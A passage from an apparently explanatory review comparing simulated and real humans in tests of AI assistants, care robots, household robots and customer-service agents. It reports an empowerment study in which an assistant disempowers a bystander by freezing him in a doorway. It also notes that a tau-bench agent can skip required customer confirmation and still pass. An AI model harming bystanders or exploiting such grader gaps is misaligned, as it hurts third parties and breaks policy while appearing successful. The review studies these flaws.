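| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each row covers 100 randomly generated layouts. The objective made a significant difference only in the last two rows. The researchers suggest that an assistant focused on the user's target treats the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing him. The empowerment calculation already assumes that everyone else moves at random, so it gives the assistant less reason to freeze him.

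The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the equally weighted sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised his empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user scored significantly fewer points. The researchers chose the equal weights themselves, and an assistant in an office full of people would need a weight for each person.

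### Possible harm and frequent harm

Yang and colleagues call disempowerment a general phenomenon, citing rates from 27% to 96%. Those rates are shares of artificial layouts and depend heavily on how the layouts were generated. The generator starts the user where boxes can trap her and keeps the remaining boxes away from the bystander's route, which probably leaves him more freedom to lose. The 96% comes from a separate set of layouts in which people had to fetch a key first. The empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of those 110 layouts, which were then used in the joint-objective experiment, compared with 27% to 56% of layouts in the main experiment.

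The definition also makes the middle of the range hard to interpret, because it counts any drop, however small. If the researchers applied it literally, random error in the estimates would make an assistant with no real effect on the bystander seem to disempower him in about half the layouts. Rates of 43% to 61% are therefore weak evidence of widespread harm, though 96% is far too high to explain this way. The comparison with a random assistant may also hide some harm, because a random assistant that can freeze people presumably does so sometimes.

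The study is still an *existence proof*, a demonstration that something can happen. One clear example is enough to show that an assistant with no ill intent can harm third parties, and the freezing assistant is one. The study also gives developers specific behaviors to look for, such as an assistant that stops in a doorway and stays there.

Estimating how common this harm is would require sampling the places where people will use assistants and recording how often one person's convenience limits what another can do. The estimate would also need to include bystanders who react. The bystander on the grid keeps walking into the assistant, while a person in a real kitchen would ask it to move, complain to its owner, or switch it off. Those reactions might make lasting harm rarer than on the grid, unless the assistant learns to avoid them.

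## Assistive Gym and its successors: robots that give physical care

Unlike the assistants described so far, a robot that feeds or washes someone has to touch them. A badly aimed spoon can hurt, so researchers have good reason to begin in simulation. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) introduced a free physics simulator in which robots practise six kinds of care: scratching an itch, wiping an arm, giving a drink, feeding from a spoon, pulling a hospital gown over an arm, and lifting an arm that hangs off the bed.

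### The simulated patient

The simulated person has an average male or female body with 40 movable joints. A neural network trained on motion-capture recordings blocks arm positions that a real arm couldn't reach. At the start of each attempt, the software also gives the person one of three limitations:

- *Tremor* makes a joint's target angle jump back and forth at every timestep, by up to 20° either side of where it should be.
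- *Joint weakness* multiplies the strength of every joint by a random number between 0.25 and 1.
- *Limited range of motion* multiplies how far each joint can turn by a random number between 0.5 and 1.

The software draws these numbers uniformly at random, and none of them is tied to a particular diagnosis. Each attempt lasts 20 seconds (200 timesteps). Small spheres represent food and water.

### Comfort as a list of penalties

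The robot's reward at each timestep is the sum of a task reward, for things like getting food into the mouth, and a comfort reward, which is never positive:

$$r_H = -\left(0.25\,C_v + 0.01\,C_f + 0.05\,C_{hf} + C_{fd} + C_{fdv} + 0.01\,C_d + 0.01\,C_p\right).$$

The terms penalise hand speed ($C_v$), force away from the target ($C_f$), force above 10 newtons near the target ($C_{hf}$), spilling food or water on the person ($C_{fd}$), food or water entering the mouth too fast ($C_{fdv}$), clothing that presses on the body ($C_d$), and high pressure from large tools ($C_p$). Designers switch off the terms that don't apply to a task.

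Suppose a one-armed robot moves a spoon 60 cm to someone's mouth and is penalized only for speed, high force and spilling. A slow motion takes three seconds and goes smoothly. A fast one takes one second, presses on the lips with 14 newtons for two timesteps and spills three pieces of food. The paper defines $C_v$ as the sum of the speeds of the two hands, with a single arm counted twice. The other formulas are only in the source code, so this example assumes that a force above the limit adds a penalty equal to the full force in newtons, and that each spilled piece adds 1.

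| Penalty | Slow: 0.2 m/s for 30 timesteps | Fast: 0.6 m/s for 10 timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 30 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 3.0 | 10 × 0.25 × 1.2 = 3.0 |
| High force | 0 | 2 × 0.05 × 14 = 1.4 |
| Spilled food | 0 | 3 × 1 = 3.0 |
| Total comfort reward | −3.0 | −7.4 |

The fast motion scores worse, but its speed is not the reason. Summing speed over equal timesteps gives the distance travelled, so both motions receive the same speed penalty. Apart from a small effect of discounting, the term discourages detours rather than fast movement. If the formula squared the speed, the fast motion's penalty would be three times the slow motion's.

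The weights also determine how one harm trades off against another. Under the same assumptions, pressing on someone's lips with 20 newtons for one timestep carries the same penalty as dropping one piece of food on them. Someone with sore skin might prefer the dropped food, but every simulated patient has the same weights.

### How much the simulated patient helps

Erickson and colleagues trained the robots with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, for 50,000 attempts per task. In one version, the simulated person held still. In the other, they also trained the person, using the same reward as the robot, and it learned to move its head or arm in helpful ways. The table gives the success rate of the robot with the highest reward on each task, which isn't always the same robot in both columns.

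| Task | Person holds still | Person trained to help |
|---|---|---|
| Scratching | 54% | 68% |
| Bathing | 24% | 81% |
| Feeding | 88% | 99% |
| Drinking | 72% | 79% |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% |
| Lifting an arm | 8% | – |

Success rose by an average of 30 percentage points on the five tasks tested both ways. In one case the person learned to turn an arm so that the robot could reach an itch underneath. But because the robot and the person trained together, the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the robot performing better and how much from the person helping more. The researchers left arm lifting out of the second test because the trained person could often lift the arm without help.

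### Real people meet the simulated robots

In a *human-in-the-loop test*, a real person controls the human role in a simulated world. Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) used this kind of test to check care robots in *Assistive VR Gym*. Participants moved the simulated person's head, waist and arms using a virtual reality headset and two handheld controllers. They sat in a real wheelchair or lay on a real hospital bed that matched the virtual one. Researchers have since used human-in-the-loop tests for housework too.

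Eight able-bodied people aged 19 to 24 each took part in 16 attempts of 20 seconds, covering four tasks, two robots and two versions of each robot's training. The PR2 stands beside the person, and the Jaco is an arm fixed to the wheelchair or a table. In the original version of the training, the robots trained with people who held still. The researchers developed the revised version after watching the original fail with members of their own laboratory.

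| Task | PR2: original in simulation | PR2: original with people | PR2: revised with people | Jaco: original in simulation | Jaco: original with people | Jaco: revised with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 77% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking | 59% | 75% | 75% | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching | 35% | 25% | 45% | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Bathing | 13% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
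| Average | 46% | 50% | 55% | 46% | 16% | 37% |

In simulation, the PR2 and the Jaco each succeeded 46% of the time. With people, the PR2 succeeded slightly more often than in simulation, and the Jaco about a third as often. When the robots failed, they were far from completing the task. The PR2 moved away from people it was supposed to wash, and the Jaco folded itself behind the wheelchair instead of scratching an arm.

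The main problem was that the simulated bodies varied too little. Every simulated man had the same torso height, as did every simulated woman, and none bent at the waist, whereas real people vary in height and lean. For the revised version, the researchers drew torso heights from a 20 cm range, tilted the waist joints by up to 10° in either direction, and retrained the robots in the same way.

This raised average success across both robots from about 33% to 46%. On a seven-point scale, participants tended to disagree that the original robots succeeded but to agree that the revised ones did. But the Jaco got worse at feeding, and neither robot ever passed the bathing test, which required wiping 30% of the markers on the arm. Participants practiced only with the revised robots, which may have improved those robots' results a little. Some of the success rates for the revised robots are also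 puzzling, because eight pass-or-fail attempts can't produce a rate of 42% or 45%.

The revised robots scored about the same in simulation as the originals, so simulated scores alone gave no reason to prefer the revised robots and no sign that the originals would fail with people.

Erickson and colleagues also compared the corrected bodies with the participants and found no significant difference in torso height (p = 0.29) or head position (p = 0.26). This is weak evidence of a match because there were only eight participants. They were healthy young adults, who can lean towards a spoon. Adding waist movement made the simulated person more like them, but not necessarily more like someone with a spinal cord injury, who may be unable to lean at all.

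### Assistax: more speed and more partners

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds this kind of simulator to run on graphics processors. It has five tasks: scratching, bathing, feeding, arm lifting and tooth brushing. On the bathing task, 1,024 parallel copies of Assistax together run about 40,000 timesteps per second, compared with 97 for a single copy of Assistive Gym. The advertised speed-up of 412 times comes from this comparison. The researchers estimate that a full training run takes 20 minutes instead of about eight hours, which is roughly 25 times faster.

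The speed required a less realistic simulation. Boxes and capsules replace detailed shapes, and nothing is soft, so there is no cloth and no dressing task. The simulated person still has tremor, weakness or limited movement, but can move only three arm joints or two head joints. The person cannot lean at the waist, a movement that mattered so much in virtual reality.

Preferences, on the other hand, now vary from person to person. Each simulated person has a preferred range of speed and of contact force, a dislike of repeated poking, and a weight for each. For speed and force, the score for a value $x$ is

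$$\text{Pref}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_{\min} \le x \le x_{\max}, \\ \exp\left(-\dfrac{(x-c)^2}{2w^2}\right) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the middle of the preferred range and $w$ is half its width. The default speed range is 0.06 to 0.14 metres per second. A hand moving at 0.1 m/s scores 1, the slow spoon from the earlier example scores 0.04, and the fast one scores practically nothing. This formula does penalise haste, but a robot holding perfectly still also scores only 0.04, which is odd for feeding, where the spoon should stay steady while the person takes a bite.

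For each task, the researchers trained 630 simulated people, each together with a robot, then discarded the robots and published the simulated people as partners for training and testing other robots. In the main experiment, a new robot trained with five of them and was tested with the other 625. It scored clearly worse with the unfamiliar partners, almost entirely because it failed to adapt to their preferences. The researchers had deliberately made the test hard by choosing the five who cared most about speed for training. The gap shrank considerably when they chose training partners at random or used more of them, much as varied partners helped in Overcooked.

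When these preferences are switched on, Assistax includes them ($\theta$ in the assistance game) in what the robot observes. It therefore tests whether the robot can act on unfamiliar preferences, but not whether it can work out what someone wants.

### Are partners trained by reward evidence about patients?

All 630 partners in the library came from the same procedure, which rewards a simulated body when the task goes well, so they are not equivalent to a large sample of patients. Some cooperation is realistic, though, because people who need care usually want it to succeed. Erickson and colleagues also cite earlier work on dressing in which training the person and the robot together produced more lifelike movement.

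The Minecraft study gives reason for doubt, since the simulated builders trained only on reward were the worst at predicting real players. Care partners could be even less realistic, because they have practised with a robot for millions of timesteps, while a new patient has had no practice. A trained partner never gets tired or annoyed, and it learns to turn away only if doing so raises the score. Hinckeldey and colleagues don't compare their partners with recordings of patients, and they acknowledge that such partners miss much of the complexity of human behaviour.

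The partners are therefore better evidence about robots than about patients. If a robot copes with only one style of partner, it probably isn't ready for a care home. A failure still needs checking, because the researchers found at least one partner in the scratching task that worked well only with the robot it had trained with. A robot that succeeded with all 630 partners would be flexible within the settings the designers chose, but we couldn't estimate from this how often it would succeed with patients.

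### Meals outside the laboratory

Most of the detailed evidence from real use concerns feeding. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that picks up bite-sized food with a fork. Six people with motor impairments each ate a meal with it in a cafeteria, office or conference room, and one of them then used it at home for ten meals over five days. In the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), Nanavati explains that researchers ran earlier studies in the laboratory to isolate one part of the system, which required controlling everything else about the meal.

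In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) first asked 21 people who need help with eating what they would want from a robot. They then tested their robot at home with two people, who each ate three meals: one alone, one while watching television and one with company.

**Posture and surroundings.** Nanavati's home user couldn't sit up two days in a row, so he alternated between his bed and his wheelchair. The plate height and bed tilt changed, and the arm had to move around a laptop and his mouth-operated joystick. He adjusted the robot's stopping positions before every meal. Reflections from his forehead once interfered with the face detector, so a caregiver put a cap on him. One of the FEAST users leans forward to take a bite, while the other can barely move his neck and needs the food placed inside his mouth. The simulators cover a little of this variation by changing head angle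 or arm position, but they give the robot the head's exact location, so bad lighting can't cause a mistake.

**Food.** Attempts in both simulators begin with the utensil already in position, and in Assistive Gym the food is already on the spoon. In the six meals away from home, the robot picked up food on 65% to 88% of its tries. At home it managed a caregiver's carrots but not her courgettes, and the user expected ramen to be difficult. Rainbolt and Sathanur (2026) report that people also have views on how much a spoon should hold and how the robot should carry it. Simulated scores can't reflect any of this if the task doesn't include picking up food.

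**Interruptions.** A typical bite took 1 to almost 2.5 minutes in the six meals, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. During that time people may cough, join a conversation or lose interest in the bite, whereas the simulated patient is always ready to eat and never talks to anyone. Full-screen pop-ups kept covering one participant's controls. In an earlier phase of *WAFFLE* (2025), which uses wearable sensors to judge when someone is ready to eat, participants opened their mouths in anticipation and accidentally stopped the robot. One FEAST user had to invent a signal, holding his mouth open for longer, so that he would not trigger the robot whenever he talked.

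A simulated patient can move an arm or a head but can't pause the robot, take over or change its settings. Nanavati's home user steered the arm himself when face detection failed, and later saved a position from which one button press brought the fork to his mouth. Eating this way took longer than with a caregiver, but he called it "weirdly empowering".

People also differ in how much initiative they want from a robot. In *WAFFLE*'s home tests with two people, one used the least assertive setting and the other chose the most assertive. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) asked people with severe physical impairments about a robot's speed, how often it should notify them and how close it should come. Of these, Assistax covers only speed. The preference study used a mock kitchen and a hidden person operating the robot's arm, so it tested ways of learning preferences, not the robot's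 skill. People interviewed for FEAST said their preferences change from meal to meal and with their energy, whereas a simulated preference stays fixed throughout an attempt.

Nanavati's home user expected his caregivers to feed him themselves if the robot took too long to set up, and he thought that would be reasonable. Neither simulator includes a caregiver or counts set-up time, so a robot's simulated score could keep improving without the robot becoming worth setting up.

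### What the home studies can and can't establish

Like the study of bystanders on a grid, these studies can reveal problems but can't show how common they are. The home tests of the two feeding robots involved three people, all of whom had helped design the robots and co-authored the papers. Researchers were also present at the meals, and their presence changed at least one meal. Nanavati's user said that without them he would have taken a bite every half hour while working. The robots used designed sequences of movements, not behaviour learned in Assistive Gym or Assistax, so the studies don't directly measure either simulator's sim-to-real gap.

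*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) reports that few robots have been used repeatedly in homes. In its own study, people controlled a mobile robot over an extended period through sensors that detect muscle signals. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) lists cost, complexity and limited adaptability as lasting barriers, and finds that no feeding system yet both supports eating in company and adapts to each individual.

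*Physical Twins* (2026), one of the newest proposals, adds a physical stage between the simulator and the patient. It describes a full-size replica of a patient, with joint limits like those of a human shoulder, which a real robot can lift and move. The replica lets researchers test real forces without risking an injury, which they can't do with a simulator or a headset. It would not help them study interruptions or the wish for control, which depend on how a person behaves.

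## Habitat 3.0 and PARTNR: shared housework in simulated homes

A robot that feeds or washes someone stays within arm's reach of one person, but housework takes place across several rooms, and two helpers can block a doorway or do the same job twice. To study how a robot and a person share this work, *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulator of furnished homes in which a robot does chores with an animated person. Two later projects, PARTNR and PACT, run in the same simulator and add written instructions and daily routines.

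### A body, a walk and an errand

The simulated person has a skeleton of bones connected by rotating joints, with a skin over it. The skeleton determines what the body bumps into, and the skin affects only how it looks. The simulator keeps 12 ready-made bodies and moves them by combining stored pieces of motion:

1. A route planner marks points along a path that avoids the furniture.
2. The figure turns on the spot to face the next point. It then repeats one recorded walking cycle, a left step and a right step, until it arrives.
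3. To reach for something, the figure blends stored poses in which one hand touches various points around the body.
4. When the hand arrives, the software attaches the object to it.

These shortcuts keep the simulation fast. A home with a person and a robot runs only about 11% slower than one with two robots.

A separate program chooses the errands. In the main task, the pair must move two objects to new places. Some simulated people follow a script, such as always moving the same object, moving both, or standing still. Others are neural networks trained alongside a robot.

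A simulated figure can therefore look and move realistically without having realistic intentions. In another Habitat task, the robot has to find and follow the figure, which walks like a person but only between random points. A robot can learn from this to keep its distance and back out of a narrow passage, but it can't learn that someone carrying laundry is probably going to the washing machine, because the figure never has a reason to go anywhere.

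### Thirty people at a keyboard

Habitat 3.0 also lets a real person control the figure with a keyboard and mouse or a virtual reality headset, which allows human-in-the-loop tests like the earlier one with care robots. The person can change plans, step aside or guess what the robot is about to do, and nobody gets hurt if the robot moves the wrong way. But the person still pursues a goal the researchers chose, using a body that can only walk, pick things up and put them down.

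Puig and colleagues asked 30 people to do the two-object task ten times in each of three conditions: alone, with a robot trained with a single partner, and with a robot trained with three scripted partners. The researchers varied the order of the conditions because people get better at the controls with practice. For the same reason, nobody repeated the same episode with and without a robot, so the researchers estimated average times with a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and homes.

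Both robots clearly helped people finish faster. People needed about 1,253 timesteps alone, 937 with the single-partner robot and 1,015 with the three-partner robot. Puig and colleagues also claim that their automated tests can indicate how robots will rank with real people. The table compares the human results with those from the automated tests, which used ten simulated partners, mostly unfamiliar to the robots. Efficiency is the person's time alone divided by the pair's time.

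| Measure | Simulated partners: single-partner robot | Simulated partners: three-partner robot | Real people: single-partner robot | Real people: three-partner robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Efficiency | 106% | 102% | 134% | 123% |
| Share of objects moved by the robot | 45% | 53% | 36% | 44% |
| Episodes with a collision | 25% | 17% | 12% | 13% |

The robots rank in the same order in the simulated and human tests on efficiency and on the robot's share of the work, but not on success or collisions. The three-partner robot's large lead in simulated success disappeared with people, and the human results on collisions are practically tied. A developer who chose by simulated success would have picked the robot that saved people less time.

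Even the match on efficiency is weak. In simulation, the four-point difference is much smaller than the variation in the results, which was ±34 points for the single-partner robot. With people, the difference in time just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053).

The researchers trained six kinds of robot but tested only two with people, so a random guess had a 50% chance of ranking them correctly. Testing all six would have given 15 pairs to compare, and a random guess would have had a 1 in 720 chance of getting the full ranking right. The study therefore shows that simulated and human rankings can agree on some measures, but not that they usually do.

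Habitat 3.0 provides better evidence about why results with simulated partners and real people differ. The robot trained with a single partner had learned to fetch one object and leave the other to its partner. It usually failed when a simulated partner went for the same object. Real people noticed what the robot was doing and fetched the other object, much as Overcooked players learned to step around an agent that did not give way.

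### Writing 100,000 chores

Moving two objects between known places is a small part of housework. In *PARTNR*, Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) used language models to generate 100,000 written tasks for 60 simulated homes. Some tasks can be done in any way. Others require a specific arrangement (books next to each other), a specific order (candles off the table before the plates go on), or an action that only the human can perform, such as washing dishes.

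The team produced the tasks in four stages:

1. A language model received a list of a home's rooms, furniture and available objects. It wrote tasks and said where the objects should be at the start.
2. Software set up each task in the simulator and rejected impossible ones, such as clearing a living room in a home without one.
3. The remaining tasks kept returning to the same dishes and kitchens, so people edited them until the team had 1,000 varied and verified examples.
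4. The language model adapted those examples to other homes. "Clear all dishes from the living room" might become "Clear all toys from the bedroom."

The researchers had to discard or edit about 90% of the instructions the model wrote freely, but only about 10% of those it adapted from examples.

Each task also needs a program that checks whether the pair has completed it. If the instruction is to bring two cups to the kitchen, fill them and take them to the dining table, the program has to check that the pair did all three in the right order, using the same two cups throughout. A second language model wrote these programs. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 92% when it was given a corrected program for a similar task.

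Given the two error rates, about 83% of the automatically generated tasks have both a sound instruction and a sound check. Annotators reviewed all 2,000 validation and test tasks but only 2,000 of the training tasks, so roughly one in six of the remaining training tasks is probably faulty. The team also removed tasks that people had failed to complete in six attempts, which helps explain the high human success rates below.

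### A second person helps, a language model slows people down

Chang and colleagues recruited 129 people without special expertise to do PARTNR tasks in the simulator. Some worked alone, and some worked in pairs, with one person controlling the human figure and the other the robot. Others worked with a robot controlled by a language model, either Llama 3.1 70B or a much smaller 8B model that the team had fine-tuned on the larger model's successful attempts.

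| Who did the task | Success | Timesteps | Share of subtasks done by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| Person and 70B model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| Person and fine-tuned 8B model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

Compared with working alone, people took 22% less time with a human partner, 40% more with a robot run by the 70B model, and 13% more with one run by the 8B model. The success rate hardly changed, because people could make up for the robot's mistakes. When a language model also played the human, the pair succeeded only about 70% of the time.

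Simulation predicted part of this. Two language models, each controlling one body, took longer than one model working alone, partly because they repeated each other's work. But simulation showed little of the difference between the two robots. The 8B model's robot needed 2% fewer timesteps than the 70B model's with a simulated human, and 19% fewer with real people. Chang and colleagues attribute its advantage with people to speed, since the small model responds 8.6 times as fast. A real person presumably keeps working while the robot's model chooses its next action.

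That may also explain why the robot did about 60% of the subtasks with a simulated human but only 16% to 26% with a real one.

Timesteps don't measure how much effort a task takes. With the 8B model, people took longer to finish than they did alone, but they did only about three quarters of the subtasks themselves. Someone who finds it painful to bend down might gladly accept that delay, although a person in a hurry would do better alone.

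### Results with newer models

These models date from 2024, so the results describe early language-model robots. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) tests newer models on *PARTNR*, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and *LLawCo* (2026) presents a version in which the agents can talk.

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent results. It tested four language models on the 1,000 validation tasks, with the same model playing both the human and the robot. DeepSeek V3.2 had a success rate of 83.6% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 81.2%, while the older Llama 3.1 70B reached 77.5% at best. Neither of the newer models is among the strongest of late 2026, so current systems could probably do better.

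Gemini and DeepSeek both had their best success rates when each agent could see what its partner was doing whenever they were in the same room. Success rose by about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error, but wasted effort fell from 44% to 33% for Gemini and from 38% to 28% for DeepSeek. Telling the agents to predict their partner's next action lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons, perhaps because an agent leaves a job undone when it wrongly expects its partner to do it.

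The robot did more than half of the subtasks in every run, but it usually finished first and left the simulated human to work alone. One likely reason is that only the human can do jobs such as cleaning and filling, which often come last. Szlatincsán and colleagues warn that a robot in a real home could also leave a person working alone and still score well on the number of subtasks completed.

The agents in the study had perfect object recognition and physical skills. Newer models completed more PARTNR tasks than older ones when each worked with a copy of itself, but the study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether newer models would still slow a real person down.

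### Ten simulated people and a robot that can ask

A PARTNR task ends when a chore, such as putting away the dishes, is done, but a household robot would see the same people every day and could learn their habits, such as that one of them exercises on Tuesdays. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how such a robot should decide when to ask a question. It simulates people using a method from *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

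Each of the ten simulated people has a written profile with a job, habits and personality scores. Every hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., a language model reads the profile, the time and the person's recent activities, and chooses an intention for that person, such as setting the table for dinner. It then divides the intention into three or five tasks. The robot watches the first task and must work out how to help with the rest. At the end of each day, the robot gets feedback that it can use the next day.

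PACT adds two decisions to each hour. The robot first guesses the person's intention and decides whether to ask about it. It then guesses the specific tasks and decides whether to ask about those. A budget limits the number of questions. He and colleagues score the result with *Clarification Utility*:

$$U = \frac{C}{T + K},$$

where $C$ is the number of hours in which the robot helped correctly, $T$ is the total number of hours and $K$ is the number of questions. Asking a question therefore costs as much as adding an hour in which the robot gives the wrong help.

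Over a 12-hour day, a robot that never asks questions and helps correctly for six of those hours scores 6/12, or 0.5. A robot that asks every hour and always helps correctly scores 12/24, also 0.5. Few people would find the two equally good, but their preference would depend on how much they disliked questions and how much trouble the wrong help caused. He et al. acknowledge that the metric penalizes every question equally.

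Robots that could ask questions generally identified intentions and tasks better than those that couldn't. The best trained versions did well with relatively few questions, while a model that only followed examples in its prompt asked the most. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the simulator replaces the robot's guess with the true intention whenever the robot asks about it. A real person might answer "just tidying up a bit", which wouldn't help the robot much. PACT tests when to ask, but not how to word a question or use a vague answer.

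### How closely the routines match real ones

The evidence that these simulated people resemble real ones comes from COOPERA. Ma, Lu and colleagues asked six people for personality information and a record of what they intended to do over five days. A language model then wrote five days of intentions from each person's profile. The researchers merged each set into one paragraph and removed the clock times. They then measured how similar in meaning the paragraphs were, using two programs that turn text into numbers.

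| Real routine compared with | SBERT similarity | OpenAI similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated routine from the same person's profile | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Simulated routine without a profile | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Simulated routine from another person's profile | 0.52 | 0.54 |

A routine written from someone's own profile resembles their record more than one written from a stranger's, so the profile clearly helps. But even a stranger's routine scores above 0.5, so a score of 0.81 doesn't mean that the simulation gets 81% of a person's day right.

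The measure mostly captures what a paragraph is about. If a profile mentions running, both paragraphs will probably mention it. With the times removed, the score can't show whether the simulated person runs at the right hour, although the robot relies on the time of day to guess what someone is doing. It would have been useful to compare two weeks in the same person's life. If those scored 0.95, then 0.81 would be less impressive, but if they scored 0.8, the simulation would be about as close as this measure can detect.

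He and colleagues cite these figures in support of PACT but collected no new ones. PACT's ten simulated people have invented profiles, so none is modeled on any of the six participants. The comparison supports the method of writing routines from profiles, but it doesn't show that any of the ten is realistic.

Ma, Lu and colleagues also showed that people could tell the simulated characters apart. Participants who were given a profile and three days of behaviour picked the day that matched the profile 76% of the time. This is evidence that the characters had distinct personalities, but they would also be easy to tell apart if their personalities were exaggerated. Their personality scores varied slightly more than is typical of real populations.

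A more direct check replaced the language model with six real people. The robot's success score differed from its score with simulated people by less than 0.02 in all four settings, for example 0.488 against 0.505 with the same person in the same home. This suggests that the simulated people were about as hard for the robot to work with as these participants. However, the participants typed their choices from the software's lists of objects and movements, which kept their behavior close to what the simulated people could do. The test also used only COOPERA's main robot, so it doesn't show whether testing with simulated people would rank several robots correctly.

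### From the keyboard to the home

Ma, Lu and colleagues cited ethics, safety and cost as reasons for not putting a physical robot in someone's home for several days. People at a keyboard can make real decisions, but these tests leave out several parts of living with a robot.

In Habitat 3.0, even a robot with learned physical skills only has to bring its gripper within 15 cm of an object for the software to move the object into it, so a wet glass or a heavy pan is no harder to pick up than anything else. Even without grasping failures, errors in learned skills cut one robot's success with familiar simulated partners from 78% to about 42%. In PARTNR, learned skills lowered success from 73% to 57%, and having to recognise objects from camera images lowered it to 30%. A real user might work around a robot that misses a cup once, but stop letting it handle glasses after it has broken two.

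**Fatigue.** Carrying a laundry basket upstairs takes the same few key presses as carrying a spoon, so the time and subtask counts can't show whether the robot took over the tiring jobs. People may also get tired of the robot, but PACT's simulated people answer a question as readily on the fifth evening as on the first morning, and Clarification Utility penalizes both questions equally.

**Privacy.** PACT's robot watches from several camera angles, keeps a history across days and infers personal traits from it. The simulated people can't object, close a door or behave differently when recorded. None of the scores penalizes a robot for collecting personal information, so a robot that remembers everything has an advantage. Keyboard studies don't test privacy either, because participants act out chores in a fictional home where they have nothing to hide.

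PARTNR doesn't test how a robot handles disagreement between the people it helps. The human and the robot share one instruction, and the checking program accepts only what that instruction asks for. If one parent wants the toys back in their box and the other has promised a child that the half-built castle can stay until morning, the robot has to decide whose request to follow or ask the parents to settle it. Some of PACT's tests rotate three people through the same home, but only one is there on any given day. The bystander experiments on a small grid showed how a robot that serves only one person can harm another, but the second person couldn't give the robot instructions.

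## Simulated customers and patients compared with real people

Customer service by chat is easier to simulate than housework, because the agent only exchanges messages and looks up or changes records, so the simulator doesn't have to imitate bodies, doors or furniture. Researchers can also replace the simulated customer with a real person and keep everything else the same. Two teams did this with *τ*-bench in 2026, and an Oxford-led group made a similar comparison with people seeking medical advice.

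### How *τ*-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, set up two imaginary businesses, an online shop with 115 test tasks and an airline with 50. Each task has four ingredients:

- The *customer's goal* is a written instruction that the agent never sees.
- The *simulated user*, originally GPT-4, reads the instruction and writes the customer's messages.
- The *agent* is another language model. It gets the company's policy in plain English, and tools for looking up and changing records.
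- The *grade* is a pass if the database matches the one correct result when the customer ends the conversation. For some tasks the agent must also have told the customer certain facts.

In one shop task, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The instruction adds that she is in debt, sad and very brief. A successful conversation goes roughly like this:

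1. Mei says what she wants, and the agent finds her account from her name and postcode.
2. The agent looks up the order and checks the policy, which allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Mei has to choose.
3. The agent works out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and tells her both figures.
4. Mei chooses the return and confirms it.
5. The agent files the return, with the refund going to her credit card.
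6. The software checks that this return is the only change to the database and that both amounts appear in the agent's messages.

An agent that filed the return without asking Mei to confirm would break company policy and still pass, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

This kind of grading works only if each task has exactly one right result. If an instruction didn't say how the customer wanted to pay, two simulated customers might choose differently, and only one choice would match the answer key. The team therefore ran trial conversations with GPT-4-turbo as the agent and rewrote each instruction until they found no ambiguity. As a result, simulated customers in *τ*-bench start with exact requests, much as the builders in Minecraft start with blueprints.

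A simulated customer words the same request differently each time, so the researchers also measured reliability. Their score pass^*k* is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^4, the chance that four of those attempts picked at random all succeeded, of 15/70, or 21%. In 2024 the best agent, GPT-4o, passed 61% of shop tasks on a single attempt and fewer than 25% in all eight attempts.

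### Real people in the customer's role

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three people did each task with GPT-5.2 as the agent, which gave 495 conversations, and then rated the agent in a survey. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer, with the same agent and tasks.

They summarised how closely each simulator resembled people in the *User-Sim Index*, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of the scores cover behaviour. For each behaviour, such as using polite words, the researchers compared the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$ using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

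$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. The score depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so a simulator that does something twice as often as people scores 67 whether the rates are 2% and 1% or 80% and 40%. A rare behaviour therefore counts as much as a common one. Because the rates are averages over all conversations, a simulator could score well even if all its customers behaved alike.

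The fifth score covers outcomes. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers at each level. The average gap, weighted by the share of tasks $w_b$ at each level $b$, is the *expected calibration error*:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b w_b\,\left|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\right|.$$

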